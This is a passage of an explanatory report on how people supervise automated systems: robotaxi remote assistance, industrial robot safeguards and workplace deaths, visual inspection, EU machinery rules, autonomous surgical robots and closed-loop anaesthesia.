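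A commentary from Stanford CIS, a law school centre on technology, points out that some robotaxis were also blocking others, so assistants may have needed to free particular cars before the rest could move. Answering calls in the order they arrive would not prioritise those cars.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software, but the two are hard to separate here. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when its service was small. A rule that produces a few calls a day from a small fleet can produce hundreds at once from a large one.

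Waymo's main remedy is to give its cars information about power cuts so that they can cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. That should shorten the queue of requests, but it also removes a human check, so it helps only if the cars were usually right. Zoox says it takes robotaxis out of service if its assistants become too busy, which avoids that risk but leaves would-be passengers without a ride.

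Emergency crews also had trouble reaching Waymo, and in one case waited almost an hour for a response. Automotive Fleet reports that rules California adopted in April 2026 now require autonomous vehicle companies to answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds. A quick answer will help a fire crew only if the person who answers can also get the car to move.

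## Supervising robots in factories

When a robot stops inside its fence, the factory usually only loses some output, whereas a stalled robotaxi can block an ambulance. A factory operator can therefore stop the machine and take time to think, which a motorway driver can't do. The danger often begins when somebody goes inside the fence to find out why the robot stopped.

### A shift with several cells

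An operator might look after four cells that weld brackets. At the start of the shift she loads parts, checks that each cell has the right program, closes the gates and presses start. While the robots weld, she walks between the cells, bringing new parts and taking away finished ones. Now and then a cell stops because a part is sitting crooked, or because dirt on a sensor makes the cell register a part as missing. She opens the gate, fixes the problem, comes out, closes the gate and restarts the cell. Occasionally she picks up a finished bracket and checks the welds.

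She does not have to watch for stoppages, because a stopped cell is obvious. But a robot that welds two millimetres off target keeps running, and nobody finds out until someone looks at a bracket.

When a crooked part stops a robot, freeing it may take ten seconds, while shutting off the power properly takes several minutes. The operator has three other cells to look after, which gives her a reason to skip the shutdown, and on most days skipping it causes no accident.

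### Safeguards that work without attention

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 of the 2025 edition treats the robot as an incomplete machine, since the danger also depends on the tool it holds and what surrounds it (ISO, 2025). Part 2 covers the whole robot cell, from design through maintenance to disposal. Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* explains that the new edition also includes a formerly separate document on collaborative applications, where people and robots share a space.

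The table lists common safeguards. A safety device triggers a protective stop automatically, whereas a person has to press an emergency stop.

| Safeguard | How it works | Does it need human attention? |
|---|---|---|
| Fence with an interlocked gate | Opening the gate stops the robot | No, but someone must check that the cell is empty before a restart |
| Light curtain or floor scanner | A person entering triggers a protective stop | No |
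| Speed and separation monitoring | The robot slows or stops as a person approaches | No |
| Force limits | The robot cannot press or strike hard enough to cause serious injury | No, if the tool and the part are blunt |
| Enabling device | The robot moves only while a person holds a switch | Partly |
| Emergency stop | A person presses a button | Yes |
| Lockout | A worker cuts the power and padlocks the switch | Yes, the worker has to decide to do it |

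Speed and separation monitoring relies on a calculation much like the one for a car's stopping distance. In simplified form, the robot has to begin stopping when the person is this far away:

S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + B + C

Here v_h is the person's walking speed, usually taken as 1.6 metres a second, and v_r is the speed of the robot towards the person. T_r is the time the system takes to detect the person and react, T_s is the time the robot then takes to stop, and B is how far it moves while stopping. C is an allowance for outstretched arms and measurement errors.

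Suppose a robot moves at 1 metre a second, its system reacts in 0.1 seconds, and it then takes another 0.3 seconds and 15 centimetres to stop. With an allowance of 20 centimetres, S is about 1.1 metres. If the robot slows to a quarter of that speed and can stop in 0.1 seconds, S falls to just under 0.6 metres. The formula does not include the person's reaction time, so the safeguard protects someone who is looking the other way. In the equivalent formula for a car, the driver's takeover time was often the largest term.

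Force limits apply where a robot may touch people. The earlier document on collaborative robots set a limit of 140 newtons, about the weight of 14 kilograms, for steady pressure on a hand, and twice that for a brief knock. Such limits do little to prevent injuries from sharp tools. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* describes tests by the German Aerospace Center in which a robot carried tools such as knives and screwdrivers. Without collision detection, the tools went deep into soft tissue.

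Sometimes a person has to be inside the cell with the power on, for example to teach the robot a new position. They then carry an enabling device, a three-position switch that lets the robot move, slowly, only while they hold it in the middle position. The robot stops if they let go or clench their hand, because a startled person may do either. Both reactions depend on the person noticing the robot coming.

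All these devices protect people from the robot. None of them protects a customer from a bad weld.

### Deaths and injuries

Layne (2023), in *Robot‐related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, found 41 deaths over the 26 years. In 32 of them, a robot moving under its own power made direct contact with the victim. The table groups the deaths by what the records mention about maintenance, which here includes unplanned repairs.

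| What the record mentions | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Unjamming, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting | 12 |
| Another described kind of maintenance | 5 |
| Maintenance of an unspecified kind | 7 |
| No maintenance | 17 |

At least 12 of the 41 people therefore died while doing the kind of job that our operator does several times a shift. The true number may be higher, because Larry Layne of NIOSH, the US workplace-safety research institute, thinks he missed some cases. US injury records had no separate code for robots, so he had to search short written descriptions for words such as "robot" and "driverless". Maintenance appears in 42% of the records from the first 13 years and 73% of those from the last 13, but this may only be because the later descriptions were fuller.

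The study also can't show how the hourly risk of unjamming compares with that of normal running, because nobody recorded the hours spent on each. But robots presumably spend far more time running than being unjammed, so a dozen deaths during unjamming is a lot for the time it takes.

Less serious injuries show a different pattern in *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1,076 claims. About 85% involved no more than a week off work. A fifth came from overexertion, such as lifting parts, and a tenth from falls, slips and trips. The descriptions often left out the details a safety engineer would most want: whether the robot was in a cage (unknown in 55% of claims) and whether it had power (unknown in 33%).

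Claims fell by 51% over the 20 years, and Suresh and colleagues suggest that newer safety standards may have helped. That is plausible, but a count of claims without the number of workers or robots is weak evidence for it, and the last year was the first of the pandemic. Suresh and colleagues also classify 76% of the claims as involving collaborative applications. Modern collaborative robots, which are built to work beside people, barely existed in 2001, so this figure does not mean that they caused three-quarters of the injuries.

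Severe injuries often involve hands, and a floor scanner that reliably detects a walking person may not detect a finger. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, an analysis of reports to the US workplace-safety regulator, calls for guards and sensors that can detect individual extremities, and for measures to limit finger amputations.

### Two people who went inside

In 1984 a die-casting operator in the United States entered a robot's cell without shutting off or locking out its power, and the robot killed him. Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin (1986), in *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee*, call it the country's first publicly documented robot-related death, though Layne dates an earlier one to 1979. According to *Novel Robotic Arm Working-Area AI Protection System*, the operator had 15 years' experience of die-casting and had taken a week-long robotics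 course three weeks earlier. The robot, which moved finished castings to a trimming machine, trapped him between its rear end and a steel safety bar.

Someone watching a robot naturally watches the end that does the work, but the back may swing too. A fixed bar that keeps people away from one danger can block their escape from another.

In June 2016 Regina Elsea, a 20-year-old agency worker at a car-parts factory in Alabama, went into a stopped robot cell with colleagues to clear a sensor fault. Nobody had locked out the power. The robot started moving and crushed her. In 2020 her employer, Ajin USA, pleaded guilty to causing her death by wilfully breaking the lockout rules.

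A robot that is waiting for a signal looks the same as one that has no power. If a dirty sensor has stopped the cell, cleaning the sensor may send that signal and start the robot moving. Workers inside the cell have to predict what the robot will do next, and locking out its power protects them even when they predict wrongly. But a hurried worker can skip lockout, so a better first safeguard is a gate that cuts power to the robot's motors when it opens and cannot be closed unnoticed while someone is inside.

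### Looking for rare defects

Inspecting finished parts is the factory task most like monitoring a self-driving car. Most parts are fine, and an inspector who misses a defect usually faces no immediate consequence.

In *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts*, Judi See (2015) tested 82 inspectors from the American nuclear weapons programme on 140 parts. Although the inspectors had a very strong reason to be careful, they rejected only 85% of the defective parts, and also rejected 35% of the good ones. See puts the industry average for catching defects at about 80%.

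People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images that resembled luggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. But Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found in 2007 that the effect largely disappeared when people could correct their last answer, so some of those misses were hasty button presses. A factory inspector may do better than Wolfe's volunteers if the line allows enough time to pick up a part again.

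Many factories now use cameras and software to inspect parts first. Suppose one part in 100 is defective, and the camera system flags 95% of the bad parts and 5% of the good ones. It would divide 100,000 parts like this:

| | Parts | Defective parts | Share defective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the camera | 5,900 | 950 | 16% |
| Passed by the camera | 94,100 | 50 | 0.05% |

Factories commonly have a person review the parts the camera flags. Defects are frequent among these parts, which should help the reviewer stay alert. But a reviewer who performed like See's inspectors would wrongly approve about 140 of the 950 defective ones. Almost 200 defective parts would then reach customers, compared with 50 if the factory scrapped everything the camera flagged. The reviewer would also keep about 3,200 good parts from being scrapped, so adding a person saves money but lowers quality.

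Checking the passed parts instead would catch some of the remaining 50, but the inspector would find at most one defect in every 1,900 parts, which makes the job poorly suited to human attention. The camera's result may also affect how people inspect the parts. In laboratory experiments published in 2017, Melina Kunar and colleagues had untrained volunteers search breast X-rays for cancers using software that marked suspicious areas. When the software failed to mark a cancer, the volunteers were more likely to miss it than they would have been without the software.

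### Jidoka

Under a principle Toyota calls jidoka, a machine stops automatically when it detects an abnormality, so that it doesn't keep making defective parts and nobody has to watch it all the time. The idea goes back to Sakichi Toyoda, whose automatic loom stopped when a thread broke. Toyota's *Production System* describes how a display board, the andon, lights up to alert workers that equipment has stopped.

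A person then has to work out what went wrong. Toyota UK's *Jidoka* explains that the factory examines the process that caused the problem to prevent it from happening again. This changes the supervisor's job from detecting faults to diagnosing them. People are much better at this than at watching a loom for faults.

Jidoka fits Bainbridge's rule that a process should shut down automatically where shutting down is simple and cheap. But it works only for problems the machine can detect. A machine can easily detect a broken thread, but it will not stop for a weld that looks normal and is weak inside unless the factory has installed a test for it.

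Fewer stoppages also give new workers less practice, as Bainbridge warned. Toyota has responded by keeping some work manual. The company says craftsmen discover the basic principles of manufacturing by working by hand, then apply them to the production line. Bloomberg reported in 2014 that workers at one of Toyota's Japanese plants were again forging crankshafts by hand, and that what they learned had helped cut waste by 10% and shorten the production line by 96%.

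These are Toyota's own results, and nobody compared them with those of a plant that stayed fully automated. But the reasoning is sound that people can't improve an automated process, or notice that it is working badly, unless they know how the job should be done.

### Factories with nobody in them

A "lights-out" factory can run without people on the production floor. The Japanese robot maker Fanuc has run parts of its factories this way for more than 20 years, reportedly for up to 30 days at a time. The Chinese company Xiaomi says the Beijing phone factory it opened in 2024 can run around the clock in the dark.

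Such descriptions come mostly from factory owners and concern the production line. People still plan the work, repair the machines and decide whether the products are good enough. The New York Times described a Philips shaver factory in the Netherlands in 2012 where 128 robots did the assembly and most of the few workers on the line checked quality.

Leaving a factory unattended makes silent faults more expensive. A cell that produces a part every 30 seconds and starts making them badly at 10 p.m. will have made 1,200 bad parts by 8 a.m. An owner who sends the night shift home therefore needs automatic measurement and automatic stops, and should limit how many parts a cell can make between checks.

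Humanoid robots are at a much earlier stage. In November 2025 the American company Figure reported that its robots had loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts at a BMW plant in South Carolina, over more than 1,250 hours. Figure's targets included placing over 99% of parts correctly and needing no human intervention during a shift. At that rate of about 72 parts an hour, a robot that just met the first target would misplace a part about every 80 minutes. That is impressive for a humanoid, but someone still has to be nearby to deal with misplaced parts.

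Also in November 2025, Agility Robotics said that its Digit robots had moved more than 100,000 containers at a warehouse in Georgia, where they work in an area separated from people. In January 2026, Boston Dynamics said that its new Atlas robot can work autonomously and that a person can also control it remotely or steer it from a tablet. Hyundai, which owns Boston Dynamics, plans to use Atlas in its Georgia car factory from 2028. The companies have published little about how many people supervise these robots or how often they step in. A video of a robot working smoothly doesn't show whether someone is controlling it remotely.

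The simplest safeguard in a factory is to cut a robot's power. This stops an arm bolted to the floor, but it makes a humanoid balancing on two legs fall over, possibly on someone. In 2025 ISO was developing a separate safety standard for robots that have to balance. A fence remains the sensible choice until such robots can stop safely next to a person.

### What European law expects of a supervisor

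The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) sets safety requirements for machinery sold in the EU, though road vehicles have their own rules. It applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a 2006 directive. Its ergonomic principles for designers include "avoiding monitoring that requires lengthy concentration", which is in line with Bainbridge's view.

The regulation also creates a formal role for the supervisor of autonomous mobile machinery, such as a driverless forklift. The machine itself must perform all the essential safety functions in its working area. Depending on the risks, it must stay inside a protected zone, detect people and obstacles near it, or both.

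The supervisor follows the machine from a distance through what the regulation calls a supervisory function. Where this function is relevant:

- the supervisor can only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state;
- they can do so only when they can see its working area, directly or indirectly, and its protective devices are operational;
- the machine must give them a complete and accurate view of what it is doing, and alert them to unforeseen or dangerous situations that require them to intervene;
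- the machine cannot run unless the supervisory function is active.

The function has to be on, but nobody has to watch it continuously, because the definition describes the surveillance as "non permanent". This is a sensible division of labour, and it gives the supervisor less power to do harm than a robotaxi's remote assistant has. A forklift's supervisor cannot suggest a route past an obstacle, and the machine's safety functions keep working whatever the supervisor orders.

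The weak point is the duty to alert the supervisor to unforeseen situations. If a forklift's sensors misidentify a person as a stack of boxes, it will not alert the supervisor. The provisions on supervision also set no limit on how many machines one person may supervise.

An EU law that took effect in July 2026 changed the rules for machines that use AI for safety but kept the January date. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the main technical requirements for high-risk AI will come through the machinery rules instead of the EU's AI Act, and that the European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to add them. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* calls this a two-year limbo. Its example is a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a colleague, so the driver has to brake, and there is no record of what went wrong.

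The gap is smaller than the example suggests. For autonomous machines with "self-evolving" behaviour, the regulation already requires records of safety-related decisions to be kept for a year. But those records exist only so that the authorities can check whether the machine complies with the law. The provision doesn't give a driver the right to see them to find out why the forklift didn't brake.

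## Supervising robots in surgery and anaesthesia

Most surgical robots do nothing by themselves. With the da Vinci, the best-known model, the surgeon sits at a console and moves two hand controls, and instruments inside the patient copy the movements on a smaller scale. *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of about 3.15 million da Vinci operations in 2025. Because the surgeon controls every movement, the problem of passive monitoring does not arise.

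A robot's appearance is a poor guide to how much it does alone. *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (2026) describes humanoid robots that removed the gallbladders of two live pigs, but a senior surgeon controlled them from a console. Some plainer machines, such as a bone cutter on a jointed arm, carry out part of an operation themselves while the surgeon watches.

### Levels of surgical autonomy

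Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017), in *Medical robotics*, proposed six levels of autonomy for medical robots, by analogy with those for cars.

| Level | What the robot does | What the surgeon does |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No autonomy | Follows the surgeon's movements | Controls everything |
| 1: Robot assistance | Guides or limits the movements | Keeps continuous control |
| 2: Task autonomy | Performs a set task, such as a row of stitches | Starts the task, monitors it and intervenes if necessary |
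| 3: Conditional autonomy | Proposes strategies and carries one out | Selects or approves the strategy |
| 4: High autonomy | Makes medical decisions | Supervises, as with a trainee surgeon |
| 5: Full autonomy | Performs a whole operation | Nothing |

In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) classified 49 robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared between 2015 and 2023. They put 42 at Level 1, four at Level 2, three at Level 3 and none higher. Their scale starts at 1, so their Level 1 includes the surgeon-controlled robots that Yang and colleagues put at Level 0. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, a review from January 2026, still uses these figures. The figures count models rather than operations, so they don't show how often surgeons use robots at each level.

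The levels are less useful for judging how closely a surgeon has to watch. Yang and colleagues write that a Level 3 surgical robot can work without close oversight, but Lee and colleagues assign Level 3 to a bone-milling robot whose cutter the surgeon watches throughout. *Surgery 4.0*, a review from August 2026, puts the same kind of milling at Level 4.

*Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* describes an international technical report on medical equipment that takes a different approach. The report divides the work into four functions: generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the result. The table shows how these functions apply to several of the robots in this section.

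| | Generates the plan | Selects it | Executes it | Monitors it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Da Vinci | Surgeon | Surgeon | Surgeon, through the robot | Surgeon |
| Water jet for the prostate | Surgeon | Surgeon | Robot | Surgeon |
| Bone milling | Software | Surgeon | Robot | Surgeon, with some automatic stops |
| Experimental gallbladder robot | Software | Software | Robot | Software, with people ready to intervene |

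Lee's scale puts the water jet at Level 2 and the bone mill at Level 3 because they differ in who writes the plan. Once cutting begins, the surgeon's job is much the same with both.

### Aquablation of the prostate

An enlarged prostate can squeeze the tube that drains the bladder. In the standard operation, a surgeon passes an instrument up the tube and shaves away prostate tissue with a hot wire loop. Aquablation removes the tissue with a robotically controlled jet of salt water from a machine called the AquaBeam.

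The surgeon places an ultrasound probe in the rectum and the jet inside the prostate. *AQUABEAM System*, Innolitics' copy of the FDA's record, describes how the surgeon then marks the anatomy on the live ultrasound image and sets the angles and outline of the tissue to remove. This plan also determines which tissue the jet must spare, such as the muscle that keeps the patient continent. The surgeon then presses a foot pedal, and the jet moves along the planned outline by itself.

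During the cut, the surgeon can watch the ultrasound image, look through a scope in the urethra, turn down the pump or stop the jet. A newer version, HYDROS, shows both images together on touchscreens, according to Medical Device Network. Its maker also offers software that helps draft the plan, so the surgeon would check a plan rather than write one.

The FDA first allowed the AquaBeam onto the American market in December 2017, largely on the basis of a trial called WATER. *Procept BioRobotics wins de novo nod from FDA for Aquabeam prostate treatment* (Perriello, 2017) reports the company's summary that the jet worked as well as the standard hot-loop operation and was safer. The published results for 181 men support this. After six months, scores on a 35-point symptom scale had fallen by 16.9 points with the jet and 15.1 with the hot loop. Within three months, 26% of the men who had the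 jet and 42% of the others had a complication that counted towards the trial's safety measure. Removing the tissue took about four minutes with the jet and 27 by hand, though the whole operation took about as long either way.

Bleeding is the main weakness, because the water jet cuts blood vessels without sealing them. In a later trial on larger prostates, about one man in ten needed a transfusion. Surgeons then began sealing the bleeding points by hand after the jet had finished, and in a later series of more than 2,000 men, fewer than 1% needed a transfusion. The surgeon must still be able to finish the operation after the robot has done the fastest part.

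These results cover the plan, the cut and the aftercare together, so they don't show how often a surgeon stopped the jet in time to prevent an injury, or failed to.

### Robotic bone milling

A surgeon fitting an artificial knee or hip has to shape the bone so that the implant sits firmly and at the right angle. The TSolution One robot shapes the bone with a rotating cutter. Planning software uses a scan of the patient to propose the size and position of the implant, and the surgeon adjusts and approves the plan.

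In the operating theatre, the surgeon fixes the leg in place and touches a series of points on the bone with a probe. The computer matches these points to the scan to locate the bone, a step called registration. The robot then mills the cavity while the surgeon watches the cutter and a monitor, with a stop button within reach. The robot also stops if it detects that the bone has moved.

Errors in registration are the hardest to see later. If the match is three millimetres out, the robot cuts a smooth cavity in slightly the wrong place, and the cutter's movement looks normal. The surgeon can check the match beforehand by touching known landmarks, which is more reliable than judging three millimetres by eye while the cutter is running.

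In 2003 Matthias Honl and colleagues reported a randomised trial in which German surgeons replaced hips by hand or with ROBODOC, an older version of this robot. The surgeons had to convert 13 of the 74 robotic operations (18%) to manual ones because the system failed. They could switch because half-milled bone stays in place while the surgeon fetches hand tools.

The operations that the robot completed were more worrying. Eleven of 61 hips later dislocated, compared with three of 80 in the manual group, and eight of the 61 patients needed another operation for dislocation or a severe limp. In each repeat operation, the surgeons found a torn tendon in a muscle that steadies the hip. The robot had cut a well-fitting cavity, and a surgeon had been present throughout.

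This was one early system, and newer machines and techniques may well do less damage to soft tissue. A large Korean trial of knee surgery, published in 2020, followed about 1,350 patients for an average of 13 years. It found no difference between ROBODOC and conventional surgery in how well the knees worked, how long they lasted or how many complications there were. The robot is precise, but it has been hard to turn that precision into a benefit that patients notice.

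Regulators do not always ask for evidence of this kind. Lee and colleagues found clinical test data for only 19 of the 49 robots, though including all three at Level 3. Most of the 49 reached the market because their makers showed they were substantially equivalent to an earlier device.

### From bowel sutures to gallbladders

Bone stays still and a surgeon can clamp it, but soft tissue stretches, bleeds and moves with each breath, so a robot operating on it can't simply follow a plan made from an earlier scan.

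In 2022 researchers at Johns Hopkins University reported that their Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) had joined the cut ends of the small bowel in four live pigs through keyhole openings. The robot generated plans for the stitches, and a person selected one. The robot then tracked the tissue and proposed a new plan if the tissue moved too far. In bench tests it placed stitches more evenly than expert surgeons did. But STAR needed specially marked tissue and followed a rigid plan, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Robotic surgery performed on a realistic model of a gallbladder*.

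The same laboratory then used a system that learns by imitation. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) had it carry out the middle part of a gallbladder removal on organs from dead pigs. The robot, a computer-controlled da Vinci, had to put three clips on an artery and three on the bile duct, then cut between the clips.

SRT-H has two neural networks. Every three seconds, the first takes recent camera images and produces the next task, a flag for whether something needs correcting, and a corrective phrase such as "move the left gripper closer to me". If the flag is on, the second network receives the correction; otherwise it receives the task. It turns that instruction and the camera images into about two seconds of movement. The developers trained both networks on about 17 hours of recordings from 34 gallbladders. They started some recordings with a missed grasp or a misaligned tool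 so that the system could learn to recover, according to the project's page, *SRT-H* (2025).

The robot completed all 17 steps on all eight test gallbladders without anyone correcting it. It corrected itself about six times per procedure, ZME Science reports. People still loaded new clips and changed the tools during automatic pauses. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary from a machine-learning newsletter, adds that the first network chose the right correction only 70% of the time. That was enough because it could try again three seconds later.

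Eight successes are encouraging, but a robot with a true failure rate of 31% would still succeed eight times in a row about 5% of the time. Small risks also add up over a long procedure. A robot that gets each step right 98% of the time would complete all 17 steps only 71% of the time (0.98¹⁷), assuming that the steps fail independently and nobody intervenes.

When a robot corrects its own errors, its supervisor has difficulty judging when to intervene. In one of the published videos, the clip applier reaches for both tubes at once before the system redirects it to one. A surgeon who stopped the robot at every such error would interrupt it about six times per operation, usually unnecessarily, but waiting for it to correct itself may let the clip close on the wrong tube.

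Axel Krieger, who leads the work, told Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025) that his team ran the robot slowly so that people could intervene. It was about 41% slower than the one surgeon they compared it with. He expects that surgeons will always supervise, and he also hopes that a surgeon tired late in the day could watch the robot do part of the operation. This might reduce the surgeon's manual work, but it assumes that a tired surgeon can monitor the robot well, which his experiment did not test.

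### Live animals in 2026

Some tests reported in 2026 were on living bodies, but the robots still do limited tasks. In *Supervised Autonomous Bimanual Suction and Cauterization for Bleeding Control* (2026), a two-armed robot sucked away fluid and sealed injuries on spleens outside the body while a person supervised. It covered an average of 82.9% of the bleeding surface across seven injuries. Whether that is enough depends on how the uncovered 17% would affect a living patient.

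Camera control is easier to hand over to a robot. *Autonomous Laparoscope Control through Unified Mechanics-Based Representation of Multimodal Intraoperative Information* (2026) describes a robot that held a keyhole camera and followed the surgeon's instruments in a live pig. In *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance*, surgeons in trials on living subjects reported less workload with an automatic camera than with a human assistant. A surgeon is also unlikely to overlook a camera that points the wrong way, because they need the picture to operate, much as a driver who is steering needs to watch the road.

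Yee and colleagues went furthest, with a robot that removed the appendix from live rabbits. They attached sensors to a surgeon's ordinary hand-held instruments, recorded 849 demonstrations on four rabbits, and trained a network to reproduce the movements. They then tested the network on four other rabbits, using two robot arms and an electric cutting tool.

The surgeon placed the instruments, handed over control, and pressed a key to tell the robot which phase came next: approach, lift, approach the cut, or cut. The surgeon could take back control at any moment. In three rabbits, the robot completed the sequence by itself in 15 to 34 seconds. In the fourth, one arm started in an awkward position and an automatic joint limit stopped it before it touched tissue, so the team finished by hand. All four rabbits survived the week of observation.

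The robot depended on the surgeon pressing the key. Software for recognising the phase had agreed with the surgeon only 24.6% of the time. In an earlier simulation, 81% of attempts reached the cutting site safely and closed on the tissue, but only 25% did when such software set the phase. A supervising surgeon who pressed the key too soon could presumably cause similar failures.

The robot also had safeguards that did not depend on the surgeon's reactions. The cutting current came on only if the network's signal for it was strong enough twice in a row, the jaws were closed, the system was armed and an operator's interlock allowed it. Software would have stopped the arms if an instrument strained the opening in the abdominal wall by more than 5 millimetres. The strain never exceeded 0.84 millimetres while the network controlled the arms, and it passed the limit that day only while a person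 was moving them.

A test on four rabbits in one day is very small, and none of these experiments involved a learned system cutting tissue in a human patient. The review of thoracic surgery notes the lack of clinical studies of autonomous surgical AI. *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (2026), a paper on removing kidney tumours, describes autonomous surgery as largely confined to academic research.

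### Closed-loop anaesthesia

The surgeon in the rabbit experiment supervised the robot for less than a minute. An anaesthetist may have to watch a machine for hours.

In closed-loop anaesthesia, a computer adjusts the dose of a drug according to its effect on the patient. Sensors on the forehead pick up electrical activity in the brain, and a monitor converts it into a number between 0 (no activity) and 100 (fully awake). The best-known scale is the bispectral index. Anaesthetists usually aim for 40 to 60 during surgery. The computer speeds up a pump that delivers the anaesthetic propofol into a vein when the number rises, and slows the pump when the number falls.

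A simple controller calculates

dose rate = R + K₁e + K₂ ∫ e dt

where R is a starting rate and e is how far the index is above its target. The constants K₁ and K₂ set how strongly the controller reacts. The K₁ term responds to the error at this moment, and the K₂ term keeps increasing the dose for as long as the patient remains too lightly anaesthetised. Real systems add limits on the dose, and some also control a painkiller.

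Controllers are good at keeping the index in range. In a trial that Ngai Liu and colleagues published in 2011, the index stayed between 40 and 60 for 82% of the time when a controller adjusted propofol and a painkiller, and for 71% when anaesthetists did. A 2017 meta-analysis of 12 trials with nearly 1,300 patients also found more time in range under automatic control, as well as lower starting doses and slightly faster recovery.

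Time in range somewhat favours the controller, because it is what the controller is designed to maximise. Patients care more about staying unconscious during the operation and avoiding a dangerous fall in blood pressure. Waking is so rare that trials of this size provide little evidence about it.

The anaesthetist still has to watch blood pressure, heart rate, breathing, oxygen and blood loss, and to know what the surgeon is about to do. They also have to question the index. Muscle activity or electrical noise from surgical tools can raise it in a patient who is deeply unconscious, and the controller would then give more of the drug than the patient needs.

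A leaking drip is harder to spot. If some of the propofol runs into the sheets, the controller pumps faster and may hold the index at its target for a while. Everybody watches the index, which looks normal, but the leak shows up as a higher dose rate. Bainbridge described the same problem in chemical plants.

A more modest kind of automation, already in ordinary use, controls anaesthetic gases. The anaesthetist sets a target concentration of anaesthetic in the patient's exhaled breath, and the machine adjusts the gas supply to reach it. The FDA approved such a system from GE in 2022. It saves the anaesthetist a lot of manual adjustment, but they still have to decide whether the target is right for the patient.

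### Why Sedasys disappeared

Johnson & Johnson's Sedasys let a doctor and nurse sedate healthy adults with propofol for a colonoscopy or similar examination without an anaesthetist giving the drug. Propofol is dangerous because a slightly larger dose can stop a patient from breathing.

The doctor and nurse set the dose. The machine monitored oxygen, breathing, heart rhythm and blood pressure, and tested the patient's alertness by prompting them through an earpiece to squeeze a vibrating handset. If the patient did not respond or breathed poorly, the machine reduced or stopped the drug. It never raised the dose on its own, so its automatic adjustments were more likely to result in too little sedation than too much.

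In a trial of 1,000 patients, those sedated with Sedasys had less severe drops in oxygen and recovered faster than those given the usual mixture of other sedatives. The trial did not compare Sedasys with an anaesthetist giving propofol, the service it could replace. The FDA rejected the machine in 2010, then approved it in 2013 on condition that an anaesthesia professional was immediately available.

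Johnson & Johnson stopped selling Sedasys in 2016 because of poor sales. Anaesthetists' organisations had opposed it, and it could not provide the deeper sedation that many doctors and patients preferred. The requirement for a nearby specialist probably also hurt sales, since the machine was meant largely to save on specialists. The withdrawal is therefore weak evidence about whether its supervision was safe.

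### How a surgeon's position differs from a driver's

| | Level 2 driver | Surgeon watching a robot cut | Anaesthetist with a closed loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | A driving licence, often with no training on the feature | Specialist training, plus a course on the robot | Specialist training, plus instruction on the system |
| Length of a run | Up to several hours | Seconds to minutes | Often hours |
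| Time budget | Often a few seconds | From under a second to minutes | Often minutes, but less if breathing fails |
| Other people watching | Perhaps a passenger | The theatre team | The theatre team |
| Is stopping safe? | Not in a live traffic lane | Usually, unless the patient is bleeding | Only if someone takes over the dosing |

Using the AquaBeam requires much more training than using a car's lane centring, which drivers can switch on without passing a course. Innolitics reports that the FDA requires hands-on laboratory work, practice on a planning simulator and support from an experienced user during real cases for the AquaBeam, and that the course must cover how to override or stop the jet.

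Stopping is also easier, since on some cutting robots the surgeon only has to lift a foot from the pedal. But a surgeon who hasn't noticed anything wrong will keep pressing the pedal, and stopping does not repair a cut the robot has already made. The arms in the rabbit experiment could move at up to 50 millimetres a second. If a surgeon takes half a second to react, an instrument moving at that speed travels 25 millimetres. That is a large distance in an animal as small as a rabbit, so automatic limits have to deal with the fastest errors. Stopping halfway through clipping an artery can also be dangerous, unless somebody is ready to finish.

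Other members of the theatre team can help the surgeon monitor the robot, but only if they can see the surgical plan as well as the video image, know what the robot should be doing, and feel able to speak up. An anaesthetist who is busy with the patient's blood pressure is not also watching the robot cut.

None of the surgical trials described here measured how well surgeons detect a robot's mistakes. The trials in patients measured outcomes such as symptoms and complications. In the gallbladder experiment nobody had to intervene, and in the rabbits an automatic limit caught the one failed start. The results for drivers cannot substitute for such measurements, because a trained surgeon watching a four-minute cut is in a very different position from a motorist in the third hour of a drive. A simple, direct test would be to shift the registration by a few millimetres in some simulated bone-milling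 operations and record how many surgeons stop the robot, and when.

### Surgeon, hospital and manufacturer

Current practice puts most of the responsibility on the surgeon. Lee and colleagues explain that today's Level 2 and 3 robots limit risk by requiring the surgeon to review and decide what the robot should do. This is reasonable when the surgeon drew the plan and can see whether the robot is following it, but less so when software wrote the plan and the error is a few millimetres that a person could not see.

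The hospital decides whether to buy the robot, who may use it, how much training they get and who maintains it. The manufacturer is responsible for the design, the software and the warnings. In a 2017 case about an operation with a da Vinci robot, the Supreme Court of Washington State ruled that a manufacturer has to warn the hospital as well as the surgeon about a robot's dangers. That robot had no autonomy, but the reasoning seems to apply even more strongly to one that cuts by itself, because the hospital has to decide which surgeons are fit to supervise it.

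Patients also have to agree to the risk. In 2006 Germany's Federal Court of Justice considered the case of a woman who had suffered nerve damage in a ROBODOC hip operation. It held that doctors who use a new method must tell patients that it may carry unknown risks. She still lost, because nerve damage was a known risk and her doctors had told her about it.

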